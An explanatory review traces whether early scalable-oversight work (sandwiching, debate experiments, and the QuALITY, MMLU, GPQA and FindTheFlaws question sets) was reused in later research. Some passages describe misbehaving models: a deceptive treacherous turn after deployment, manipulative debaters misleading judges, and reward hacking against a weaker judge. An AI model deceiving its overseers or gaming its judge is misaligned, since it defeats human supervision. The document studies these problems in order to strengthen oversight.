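# Did early scalable oversight infrastructure carry over to later research?

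## What did the case for starting early promise?

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems on tasks where they may know or do more than their supervisors. In the early 2020s, developers steered language models mostly by human feedback. People rated a model's outputs, and training pushed the model toward the kind of output they had rated highly. This method depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. Ajeya Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* (2021) describes how it could fail. Raters can penalize a model for plainly stealing money, but a capable enough model might still profit from financial contracts too convoluted for any rater to recognize as theft. Raters could prevent this by marking down everything they didn't understand, but that would make the model much less useful.

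Between 2021 and 2023, researchers began building the tools and skills to study this problem with the models they had, which were weak by later standards. They wrote tests and question sets, recruited human judges, made arrangements with contractors and learned to run experiments on human subjects. Part of the justification was the early-start argument, the claim that oversight experiments on weak models build know-how and tools that people will need when models are strong. Cotra, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out this argument in a March 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*.

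### Sandwiching, debate and judges

Cotra's running example was health advice. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra suspected that it could give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. By default, though, it continued a prompt roughly as a random internet user might. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get the best advice it was capable of, and how they would know that they had got it.

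Sandwiching turns this kind of question into an experiment. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more able than its supervisors but less able than experts. The supervisors try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the result at the end. In Cotra's version, experts also set the standard at the start. For example, researchers would fine-tune (train further) a coding model on feedback from professional software engineers, then look for a procedure that people who cannot code could follow to get an equally good model. She suggested the same approach for questions in economics or physics, and for translation between English and French with raters who barely knew one of the languages. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first, simplified test of sandwiching. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, they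 recast the health example in this form, asking whether people with no clinical training can get only appropriate medical advice from a model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature.

The design uses experts because they can catch mistakes that nobody will be able to catch once models outperform every expert. If a procedure repeatedly works when experts check the results, people have some reason to trust it when no one can check them.

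Debate is one candidate procedure. Two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, or one attacks the other's answer, and a less informed judge decides. The exchange is meant to bring out the strongest arguments and evidence on each side. As Bowman and colleagues pointed out, debate also suits sandwiching because one debater often has to defend a wrong answer, so even a normally helpful model will try to mislead the judge.

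The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge decides whether to accept it. If judges do better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opposing debater has helped them.

The judge in such an experiment, who decides which answer or argument is right, can be a person or a language model, usually a weaker one. The difference matters for infrastructure because someone has to find, train, pay and check human judges.

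### The promise of know-how and tools

Cotra argued that engineering fields progress by building prototypes and improving them, and that people should practice what they eventually want to be good at. She also thought it safer to meet serious problems while models were too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers had time to study them. She described three ways the work could reduce long-term risk. It could produce more helpful AI assistants at each stage, leaving people better equipped for the next one. It could help researchers find or test a lasting solution. It could also build up "practical know-how and infrastructure".

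The know-how argument has several steps, and she hedged each of them. A successful approach to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) will probably involve learning from human demonstrations or feedback. It will also probably use machine-learning tools to improve on unaided human judgment. Low-level details will then affect how well the approach works, and Cotra listed the details she had in mind:

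- which people researchers select as judges, how well they train them and how much practice the judges get;
- what types of question they use to elicit judgments;
- how they combine judgments and check their quality;
- whether good off-the-shelf tools exist for improving human judgment;
- whether researchers have easy-to-use platforms for collecting good feedback.

Working on existing models would give researchers practice in all of this and leave them with tools to keep.

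Cotra's one worked example was a model that a team at OpenAI under Paul Christiano had trained in 2020 to summarize Reddit posts from human ratings. Its summaries beat those that the posters had written themselves. Cotra thought the model had not really gone beyond what the raters could evaluate, except in one meaningful sense. The team's quality controls, ways of aggregating ratings, easier framings of the question, and training and feedback for its workers gave better results than the most naive version of the method would have. This is decent evidence that details matter within a project, but weaker evidence that a later team with a different task and a stronger model would benefit from that work.

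Cotra also wrote of the tools and know-how, "I expect most of this will eventually be developed anyway." An early start promised to produce them sooner and at better quality. She thought this would matter most if timelines were short, meaning that very powerful AI was only a few years away and there was little time for the work to happen without an early push. By her standard, a platform that researchers used for years could therefore still count for little if a similar one would have appeared six months later.

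Cotra offered no money in the post and stressed that she was not speaking for Open Philanthropy. On 28 October 2021, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) invited research proposals for this kind of work, with grants of up to $1 million over two years. Cotra wrote the part on human feedback, and the projects she suggested there closely match her earlier list. She asked for models that help raters by pointing out flaws or fetching information, ways of splitting a hard evaluation into easier questions, and automated checks that discard or down-weight doubtful judgments. She was especially interested in projects that used non-expert raters on tasks needing expertise, such as legal advice or programming.

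### Objections at the time

Cotra answered several objections in the post but said she did not have a knock-down reply to all of them. One objection was that the work looked suspiciously like what a company would do for profit, since companies sell models by making them more useful. Cotra granted the overlap but thought the work would differ in practice. A company can often improve results by training a bigger model, whereas her projects took the model's size as fixed. Companies look for easy tasks, while sandwiching deliberately makes a task harder by not using the best overseers available. Companies also have good reason to hard-code rules for a single domain, but she wanted methods general enough to work in other domains and on models 100 times larger.

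A related objection was that the area was not neglected, because so many people wanted useful AI that the work would get done without a special push. Cotra guessed that spending on human demonstrations and feedback was hundreds of millions of dollars a year at the high end, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research, but that little of that money went toward exceeding human judgment. She thought that without Christiano, a paper of similar scale and quality to the summarization study might well have appeared a year or so later. She also cared about who gained the experience, because an engineer who used human feedback to improve Facebook's newsfeed would learn some of the same skills but be much less likely to spend a career on the long-run questions.

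These replies are more convincing for the experiments than for the infrastructure. A company selling a chatbot has no reason to handicap its own raters, so sandwiching was unlikely to happen by itself. But the company does have good reason to select and train raters well, check their work and build a platform that collects judgments quickly, and those are the items on Cotra's list. A reader who reviewed the post some 20 months later described a similar split, with little sandwiching work to point to but plenty of people fine-tuning language models on human feedback.

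Cotra conceded most to the objection about deceptive models. A model might behave well in training because it has worked out that it is in training, then cause catastrophic harm once deployed, a scenario that alignment researchers call the treacherous turn. Practice on a model that gives mediocre health advice may reveal nothing about that. Cotra was very uncertain how relevant her proposed projects would be to this scenario, and she called this a weakness of the set. She replied that no other line of work addressed the problem directly while being as tractable and able to absorb as many people. She thought milder cases of deception would probably appear first, and that researchers doing this work would have a decent chance of learning from them. She also thought a significant share of the risk came from more mundane failures.

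She added that the objection applied mainly to the hope of finding a lasting solution and much less to know-how and infrastructure. That seems right up to a point, since a pool of practiced judges is useful whether or not the models they judge are honest. It is less clear that the same training and question formats would work when a model is actively trying to fool the judges.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, commented on a draft just before Cotra published it. Yudkowsky's main reservation was that the proposal treated the model as a black box. Nobody knew what GPT-3 was computing or where in it the medical knowledge lay, and he had more hope for work that tried to find that knowledge than for work that only gave the model better training signals. He also doubted that success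 in sandwiching would generalize. A technique might help weak judges only because the model could not yet model human psychology in detail, or because the experimenters had applied little optimization pressure, and he wanted researchers to list such conditions explicitly. Even so, he was friendlier to the idea than Cotra had expected, and he accepted her summary of his position as "cautious relative optimism".

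Hubinger worried that making GPT-3 give useful medical advice would take a great deal of domain-specific engineering with no bearing on alignment. He preferred that people work directly on getting models to give truthful answers. Cotra partly persuaded him by arguing that a focus on honesty would draw researchers toward errors that humans can easily spot for themselves. But he still thought the benefits for know-how and infrastructure were reasonably likely to arrive by default.

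Cotra agreed with him about the default. She answered that without a deliberate push, the work would come a couple of years later and there would be less of it. They still disagreed about how much a couple of years was worth. In a footnote to the post, she put a third to three quarters of the total value on finding or verifying long-term solutions. That leaves a quarter to two thirds for know-how and better assistants together, so infrastructure was only part of her case.

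### What counts as carrying over

Researchers made five kinds of investment in these years that the argument for starting early would justify. The first was long-document tests, with questions about texts too long for a judge to read in the time allowed, so that any ordinary reader could serve as a non-expert. The second was sets of hard questions with known answers, which let experimenters score a judge without hiring a specialist each time. The third was set-ups for human judges, including the interface, the instructions, the incentives and a group of people who had practiced with them. The fourth was arrangements with outside firms or freelancers to recruit, train and pay raters. The fifth was researchers who had learned, usually from mistakes in a pilot, how to run these studies.

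Human-judge set-ups and contractor operations match the know-how passage in Cotra's post almost item by item. She did not mention datasets there, though they fit under "tools". She discussed researchers elsewhere in the post, guessing that a strong software engineer could retrain for this work in 6 to 12 months and listing work with contractors among its main tasks.

Each investment can end in several ways, including direct reuse and reuse of design. In direct reuse, a later study uses the same data, software or workforce. In reuse of design, it copies the procedure but builds its own versions of these. According to *How and Why do Researchers Reference Data?* (2023), some researchers may re-analyze a published survey's data, but many more may borrow its questionnaire or sampling design. If the same holds for oversight experiments, a count of downloads would miss most of the influence, which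 is some reason to grade reuse of design separately.

Carry-over through people happens when someone applies a skill learned on an early project to a later one, even if no data or code is reused. It is the hardest outcome to document because papers rarely record what their authors learned from earlier failures, so the evidence is limited to author lists, job moves and the occasional retrospective. Abandonment means that later researchers used neither the investment nor its design, and that the people involved took their experience to unrelated work. An investment can have more than one outcome. For example, a team might discard its software, keep its procedure and rehire half of its judges.

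Citations are a poor guide to whether research infrastructure was used. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues, 2021) examined the studies that cited 81 papers written to share datasets with other software-engineering researchers. Of 1,169 citations, 440 came from studies that used the data and 729 from studies that only mentioned it. About a third of the datasets had no users. Oversight research is a much smaller literature and its proportions may differ, but the gap is wide enough that a long list of citing papers is weak evidence of use by itself.

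Many of the real uses that Kotti and colleagues found came from the teams that had made the data. That still counts as direct reuse, and it shows that the work benefited its makers, but it is much weaker evidence that they had built infrastructure for a field. Review articles can also inflate citation counts. In neuromorphic computing, which designs hardware and algorithms modeled on the brain, most of the yearly citations to datasets come from large reviews, according to *LAND* (2026).

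Citations can also undercount reuse. *How are research data referenced?* (2025) notes that researchers use some data only as background, with no new finding to report, and may not think to mention it. A team that tested its judging interface on an old question set before writing a new one could easily leave no record of it. The methods section of a later study is better evidence, since it should record whose questions the judges answered, who the judges were and what software they used.

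## Was the long-document reading test reused?

The long-document test was reused often. At least ten debate studies between 2022 and 2026 took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about English texts of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A group at New York University published it in December 2021. They did not build it for oversight research, and some of the features that later proved most useful were by-products.

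### How the group built it

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created *QuALITY* to help researchers build and test models that understand long documents. Most of the best language models could then process only a few hundred words. Most question sets used short texts, and readers could often answer questions about longer ones from a single short excerpt. The group wanted questions that depended on the whole text. Their stated reasons did not include supervising AI systems, so QuALITY was only partly an oversight investment. But by April 2022, Alicia Parrish, one of its lead authors, was using it to test debate.

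The group collected 381 openly licensed texts. Of these, 285 were stories, mostly science fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg, and the rest were articles from *Slate* magazine and other nonfiction. The group hired 22 writers through the freelancing platform Upwork, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions about it with four answer options. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then answered the questions under two conditions.

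Untimed validators read the whole text before answering. They also judged whether each question had a single clear answer, how much of the text a reader needed to answer it, and which wrong option was most tempting. The group kept a question only if a majority agreed on the answer and a majority found the question clear. That left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

Speed validators saw the question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Five validators tried each question. If most of them got it wrong, the question went into a subset called HARD and its writer earned a bonus. HARD contains 3,360 questions, about half the set.

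People who had read the texts without a time limit answered 93.5% of a sample of questions correctly, and 89.1% of the HARD ones. The best model tested scored 55.4% overall and 46.7% on HARD, compared with 25% for guessing. It could not process a whole text, so a separate program first picked out passages that seemed relevant to the question. Writing and checking the questions cost $9.10 each, or about $61,000 for the published set.

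The two groups of validators were as useful to oversight researchers as the questions. Readers given 45 seconds usually failed on HARD questions, while similar readers with enough time usually succeeded. Researchers could therefore get both non-experts and experts from the same pool of people just by controlling who read the story.

### Hiding the story from the judge

The first debate experiments kept a time limit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the text, along with written arguments and excerpts chosen to support them. Six months later, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments. Neither version helped the judges much.

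Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then removed the judge's access to the text. In this hidden-passage design, only the debaters can read the text, so the judge lacks information regardless of ability.

One QuALITY question shows how it works. It appears in Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*. In the story, Ann Hartley has ordered goods from a company called Hartshorne-Logan and has written to complain that they have not arrived. The next day the mailman brings a letter from the company. It says that Ann must reduce her debt before the company can fill the order, and she realizes that it must have crossed with her complaint in the mail. The question is what Ann did not receive from Hartshorne-Logan. Under Michael and colleagues' rules, a debate on it would go like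 this:

1. The researchers cut the four answer options to two. They keep the right one, which here is a reply to Ann's complaint. They pair it with the wrong option that untimed validators most often named as the best distractor. In Wang and colleagues' two-option version, the wrong answer is a letter about money owed.
2. They assign each answer at random to one of two debaters, who can both read the whole story.
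3. The debaters write opening statements at the same time and then take turns. Each turn can run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations. The software highlights quotations that match the story word for word, so the judge knows that they are genuine.
4. The judge reads the question, the two answers, the arguments and the quotations, but never the story. He or she can put questions to the debaters, gives a probability for each answer and decides when to stop. Each extra round costs the judge a little of his or her score, because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story.
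5. The researchers check the judge's choice against QuALITY's answer key.

The debater with the wrong answer might claim that the company's letter was its reply to the complaint, so Ann did get one. The opponent can then quote the sentence in which Ann realizes that the letter is not a reply. A judge who has never seen the story can follow that exchange and decide. The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study revealed only 3.5% of a story to their judges on average.

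This design reused two sets of validator ratings that had served only as feedback for QuALITY's writers. Ratings of the best distractor determined the wrong answer in each debate. Ratings of how much text a reader needed let Michael and colleagues remove questions that one or two sentences would settle, since a single quotation could end those debates. They also used only HARD questions, and only those about the Gutenberg stories, because nobody can know the facts of an unfamiliar piece of fiction in advance. The validators' ratings were noisy, though. Agreement was 0.21 on the best distractor and 0.12 on the amount of text needed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

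A 2021 forum post responding to Cotra's essay had described a similar design, along with criteria for choosing sandwiching projects. Besides the basic ingredients of sandwiching, a project needed room to improve on ordinary methods and a plausible plan. The post's example was answering questions about a long document when each supervisor could see only snippets of about 200 tokens. One model would pick the quotation most likely to support an answer, and another would check whether it did, with no opposing debater. The post gave the example full marks for scoring, since people who had read the whole document could check the answers. It gave only three out of five for having a model that outperformed its supervisors, because the restriction was artificial. It also warned that many questions might depend on one small piece of text, which would make oversight too easy. Michael and colleagues'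 filter dealt with that problem, but the post may not have been their source, since they credit Cotra and Bowman and colleagues for the general idea of sandwiching.

### Who used it, and what they changed

Over the next three years, researchers reused the questions but changed almost everything else about the experiments. Radhakrishnan reported experiments at the AI company Anthropic that used models as debaters in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). Khan, Hughes and colleagues compared human judges with model judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind made QuALITY one of nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on QuALITY in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*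 (2024), and *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* repeated Khan and colleagues' experiment with very little computing power. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues used QuALITY to evolve debating strategies in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). The table lists these uses by date.

| Date | Who | Questions used | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hard questions, two options | Judges had 90 seconds with the text, plus one round of arguments |
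| October 2022 | *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* | Hard questions | Added counter-arguments |
| Autumn 2023 | Radhakrishnan | Two-option version | Trained models as debaters |
| November 2023 | Michael and colleagues | HARD, Gutenberg stories, best distractor | Hid the story from the judge and used expert human debaters as well as GPT-4 |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | HARD, Gutenberg stories, best distractor | Added model judges and a program that checked quotations |
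| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | A sample of 128 | Used a random wrong option and only model judges |
| 2024 | Arnesen, Rein and Michael | Two-option version | Trained debaters against copies of themselves |
| After July 2024 | *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* | QuALITY stories and questions | Did not optimize the debaters to persuade |
| October 2025 | Reedi and colleagues | HARD, in sets of 3, 5, 10 and 100 | Evolved debating instructions over 20 generations |
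| September 2026 | Wang and colleagues | 222 pairs of questions, called QuALITY-H | Paired two questions on each story and trained judges on the debates |

All ten reused the test directly, but the early ones came largely from one circle of researchers. Samuel Bowman, the last author of the QuALITY paper, also worked on the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Radhakrishnan described his project as part of an agenda developed at New York University and Anthropic, and he thanked Bowman, Khan, Michael and Arnesen in his acknowledgments.

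Teams elsewhere later adopted the debate procedures as well as the questions. Google DeepMind's team chose QuALITY partly to make its results comparable with existing work, and based its procedures and prompts on Khan and colleagues' wherever it could. Reedi and colleagues, at the University of Groningen and the French institute Inria, followed Khan and colleagues in using HARD. Wang and colleagues, another later team, work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of Melbourne.

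QuALITY-H uses the set for a purpose nobody planned in 2021. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether training a judge on debates about one question could worsen its answers to a related one. They needed pairs of questions based on the same evidence but with independent answers. QuALITY had up to 20 questions for each story, so they could take a pair from each of 222 stories and use software to replace second questions that were too similar to the first.

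In Ann Hartley's case, the second question is which day the package reached the house, and the right answer is Tuesday. A manipulative debater defends the correct answer to the first question but also mentions that the mailman brought a letter on Wednesday. In Wang and colleagues' example, the judge trained on that debate later answers that the package came on Wednesday. For one of the models they tested, 103 of the 222 second questions had at least one rewording that exposed a loss of reliability after training on manipulated debates, compared with 90 after training on honest ones. However, average accuracy on the second questions was higher after the manipulated debates.

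### Why it outlasted the reading test

As a test of reading, QuALITY became much easier for models within a few years. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a model judge with the full story answered 92.5% of hard two-option questions correctly. That figure is not directly comparable with the 46.7% from 2021, because two options are easier than four, but reading the story was clearly no longer much of an obstacle.

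Model judges given only the question and the two answers scored 48%, no better than guessing. Withholding the story deprives a strong judge of the information it needs, just as it does a weak one. A set of hard chemistry questions doesn't ensure this, because a newer model may be able to answer them unaided, and then it can no longer stand in for a judge who needs help.

The debaters' task was also simple, since they only had to read a story and argue about it. Students on a university debate team could do this while models were still poor at it, and models could take over later on the same questions.

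### What a hidden story cannot test

Withholding the story works only if the judge has never read it. Michael and colleagues noted that GPT-4 had probably seen the Gutenberg stories in training. This didn't matter for debaters, who had the text anyway, but Michael and colleagues warned that it could spoil later experiments with model judges. The answers may have leaked too, because Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues drew their questions from portions of QuALITY whose answers were public. The New York University group kept only the test portion's answers private, for a leaderboard.

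Khan and colleagues' 48% was partly a check for this problem, and the judges they used passed. Wang and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring about small recent models. Before any training on debates, two of their judges, with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters, scored between 52% and 63% on two-option questions without the story. A much larger model could remember far more, so researchers would have to repeat the check for every new judge. Guessing is harder to rule out for people. Khan and colleagues' human judges got 60% without any help, which suggests that some of the wrong answers were recognizably wrong.

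The answer key also limits how much improvement an experiment can detect. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked their debaters whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called it arguable 10% of the time and wrong, or probably wrong, another 3%. From this the researchers estimated that even a perfect procedure would reach only about 92.5% accuracy. Their judges had reached 84% after human debates. Bowman's slides for the *Alignment Workshop 2023* suggested that there might be little easy improvement left on QuALITY after many months of intensive effort.

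Verified quotations are a more serious departure from real oversight. They give the judge facts that no debater can fake, while a patient who gets bad medical advice from a model has no such facts to rely on. Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that judges in these experiments were artificially limited to short verified quotes, which made it hard to test the advantages that debate theory predicts. Judges may succeed mainly because someone has found the right sentence for them.

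Michael and colleagues' data count against the simplest version of that explanation. Their human consultants quoted more of the story per round than their debaters did (about 400 characters against 360), but judges still did worse with consultants. Having an opponent who could challenge misleading quotations seems to have mattered as well. But in 46% of the debates that ended with a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence from the story, so finding the evidence was a large part of the skill under test.

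The test's greatest limit is that its judges lack a text, which differs from lacking ability. Once the judge in Ann Hartley's case sees the decisive sentence, they understand it as well as the debaters do, but a judge who cannot follow a proof may have every line of it and still not know which debater is right. Kenton and colleagues argued that very capable AI systems will probably differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well as in what they have read, and that experiments should include such gaps. Michael and colleagues had already conceded that they studied only a limited kind of expertise gap. They also worried about questions on which the best arguments from both sides would be too complex for a judge to follow, and a short science-fiction story is unlikely to produce many of those.

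Kenton and colleagues kept QuALITY and used the same design on two other datasets, hiding short articles from the judge in one and expert explanations of science questions in the other. In their remaining six tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. More recent studies have moved further from this design. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

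Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 items instead of using QuALITY. The items covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). The judges were members of the public and weaker models, and nothing was hidden from either. Carro, Mester and colleagues made the change partly because they wanted to study judges who already had opinions, about half of them mistaken. QuALITY's design almost rules out prior opinions, and in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began within five points of 50–50.

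### Why Google DeepMind turned to mathematics

Google DeepMind's next debate study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), used no stories. The researchers trained a model on rewards from a weaker model judge to test whether debate would prevent reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes and its rewards rise while its answers get worse. To detect this, they had to know whether each answer was correct, so they used mathematics problems, which have final answers that a program can check. They used those final answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run.

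QuALITY has an answer key too, so checkable answers alone don't explain the move. In earlier training studies on QuALITY, by Radhakrishnan and by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, each debater was assigned one of two answers to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong. The 2026 team was measuring whether a model's own answers improved, so they wanted the model to write its own solution and a critic to attack it, with no assigned sides.

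They also needed a task on which the model still had a lot to learn, both in solving problems and in criticizing solutions. Their dataset resembled the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge model could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge. The judge could see the full problem and solution, so the gap that opened between them was in ability. Hard reading questions would probably have left less room for such a gap, because models with the full story were already answering them well by 2024.

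The team expects debate to be most needed for tasks that have no answer key, such as summarizing long documents, and used mathematics as a stand-in for them.

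## What became of the other question sets?

In studies using QuALITY, anyone who had not read the story counted as a non-expert. The other well-known question sets in early oversight work relied on real differences in expertise, which is closer to the situation that worries oversight researchers. Those researchers borrowed one of these sets, MMLU, and some of them wrote another, GPQA, for oversight work. GPQA became far better known as a general test of model ability than as an oversight tool. By 2026, researchers who needed expert-level questions were mostly adapting old sets or building new ones.

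### A borrowed set and a purpose-made one

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020 to test language models. Most of the questions come from practice tests for high-school, undergraduate and professional exams. Bowman and colleagues chose it in 2022 for one half of their sandwiching experiment because many of its questions require specialized knowledge. They expected their model to have learned many of the facts but to combine them badly, so a person could still contribute.

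MMLU also came with an answer key, so Bowman and colleagues could score the answers automatically and leave out the experts who would otherwise check the results. They described this as a relaxation of the design. It meant they could not easily measure the best performance an expert might have got from the same model.

Borrowing MMLU also caused problems. As far as Bowman and colleagues knew, nobody had asked people to answer its questions before, and their pilots turned up recurring formatting errors. MMLU's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones, so the oversight study improved a general-purpose benchmark. The experiment used the corrected version of 30 August 2022. Nobody had measured how well experts would do, either, and the 90% that Bowman and colleagues used as the expert score was what MMLU's creators had supposed a committee of experts would reach. The non-expert score was uncertain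 too, because one of the five people recruited as non-experts scored 84% without help and the team left that person out of the results. Two years later, Kenton and colleagues dropped the business ethics questions, as Khan and colleagues had done, because those questions lacked clearly right and wrong answers.

Rein, Hou and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023. Five of its eight authors, including Samuel Bowman, had also worked on Michael and colleagues' debate study, which came out the same month. A sixth, Pang, was a lead author of QuALITY. GPQA contains very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer. Rein and colleagues called the questions "Google-proof", meaning that a skilled person from another field should fail to answer them even with a search engine.

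According to labindex, an unsigned online index of benchmarks, GPQA was meant to make scalable oversight experiments possible. The index lists scores of 65% for experts with doctoral-level training, 34% for skilled non-experts with unlimited internet access and 25% for guessing. GPQA therefore had a measured gap between experts and skilled non-experts, which MMLU lacked. But experts still got about a third of the questions wrong, so an experiment on GPQA would have to treat the answer key, rather than a typical expert, as the final authority.

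### What researchers did with GPQA

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study at Google DeepMind used two versions of GPQA, both with the answer choices cut to two. In the closed version, the judge and the debaters saw the same question and answers, so the debaters could help only by knowing more or reasoning better. In GPQA-extractive, the debaters also had to quote from the expert's explanation, which the judge could not see. This let the team compare a gap in ability with a gap in information on the same questions.

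They reported their main results by type of task. On the three tasks with hidden texts, which included GPQA-extractive and QuALITY, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On the five closed tasks, which included GPQA and MMLU, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 judged more accurately after a debate than when it answered alone, by a margin unlikely to be chance (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.
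- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
- Gemini Pro 1.5 also did better alone, but it was the same model as the debaters, so there was no gap for debate to bridge.

These figures pool five tasks, so they don't show how much GPQA contributed. They do suggest that debate works less well when the judge is limited by ability.

Two later projects, by Recchia and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, turned GPQA's questions into new sets. Neither project gave the questions to human judges. Their experiments did not use the gap between skilled non-experts and experts, which was the point of GPQA's design.

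Developers and evaluators of models used GPQA much more. According to labindex, it is one of the most widely adopted science tests of 2024 and 2025 and counts toward two composite measures of model ability, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The usual version is Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on Diamond.

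### Why expert knowledge runs out

A set like GPQA works for sandwiching only while the model knows less than the experts. Once the model matches them, an expert who disagrees with it is as likely as the model to be wrong, and the experimenter has only the answer key to go by. The key also has errors. The research organization Epoch AI estimates, according to labindex, that 5–10% of the questions are invalid, which would be 10 to 20 of the 198 in Diamond. A model that scores 96% misses about eight. The experimenter could not be confident that those eight were the model's mistakes, and a supervisor who accepted every answer would also score 96%. No method of supervision could then show much benefit, even though the questions would be just as hard for people from other fields.

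Debate can avoid part of this problem because an experimenter can order a debater to defend the wrong answer, however much the debater knows. But when the judge is also a model, its knowledge grows too. Carro and colleagues ran into this in 2026 with 100 items they had written about little-known technologies. Before any debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each chose the correct statement 85% of the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2 to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, a drop that could still be chance (p = 0.068). Human judges improved from 41% to 58%. Although the items were new and obscure, only the human judges found them difficult.

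### Harder problems that a program can check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) avoided expert questions. It surveyed existing benchmarks and found that most were either saturated, with top models already scoring near the maximum, or noisily labeled. It used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out an abstract rule and produce exactly the right grid. Software can check both kinds of answer, so no expert has to settle disputes. The puzzles also gave large gaps in ability between debater and judge. The debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of them alone, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

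Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. The gains were 14 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones, although one gain fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs, and the gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not explain why. On the programming problems, debate helped a pair whose debater solved 74% and judge 65%, but not a pair with a larger gap, 65% to 52%.

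The successes were the cases where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge then checked the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the result complicates the choice of a question set. An oversight experiment needs the stronger model to be better at judging answers, and a higher score on the question set may not mean that it is.

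### Answers with marked errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a set of worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, in which experts have marked or described the errors. These annotations make it possible to check whether a judge rejected a bad solution for a good reason, which can't be done with a key that has only final answers. Open Philanthropy, which had invited proposals for this kind of research in 2021, helped to fund it.

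It has five datasets, most of them built on earlier ones. In Adversarial MedQA, models wrote solutions to medical exam questions selected to cause errors, and clinicians identified the real mistakes. For GPQA Diamond Plus, experts wrote flawed solutions to GPQA questions to pair with correct ones. Modified TheoremQA has model-written solutions in mathematics and science, with flaws introduced on request. Python650 has arguments for and against the correctness of short programs. CELS has solutions in law, surgery and Lojban (an artificial language based on formal logic), with an expert verdict on each sentence.

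Recchia and colleagues had eight models decide whether each solution, or in CELS each sentence, was correct. If it was flawed, the models also had to identify the error the expert had found, and another model judged whether the two matched. The table gives the best model's result on each set. The first score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model rejects good solutions or accepts flawed ones.

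| Set | Source of the comparison score | Correct or flawed (F1): best model / comparison | Named the error: best model / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | One clinician | 0.94 / 0.55 | 80% / 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | The model o3, shown both solutions | 0.80 / none | 69% / 79% |
| Modified TheoremQA | The model o3, shown both solutions | 0.87 / none | 87% / 91% |
| Python650, judging arguments | Programmers | 0.97 / 0.89 | 77% / 60% |
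| CELS Law | Legal experts | 0.90 / 0.91 | 82% / 59% |
| CELS Lojban | One expert | 0.90 / 0.92 | 87% / 87% |
| CELS Surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 0.94 / 0.94 | 82% / 85% |

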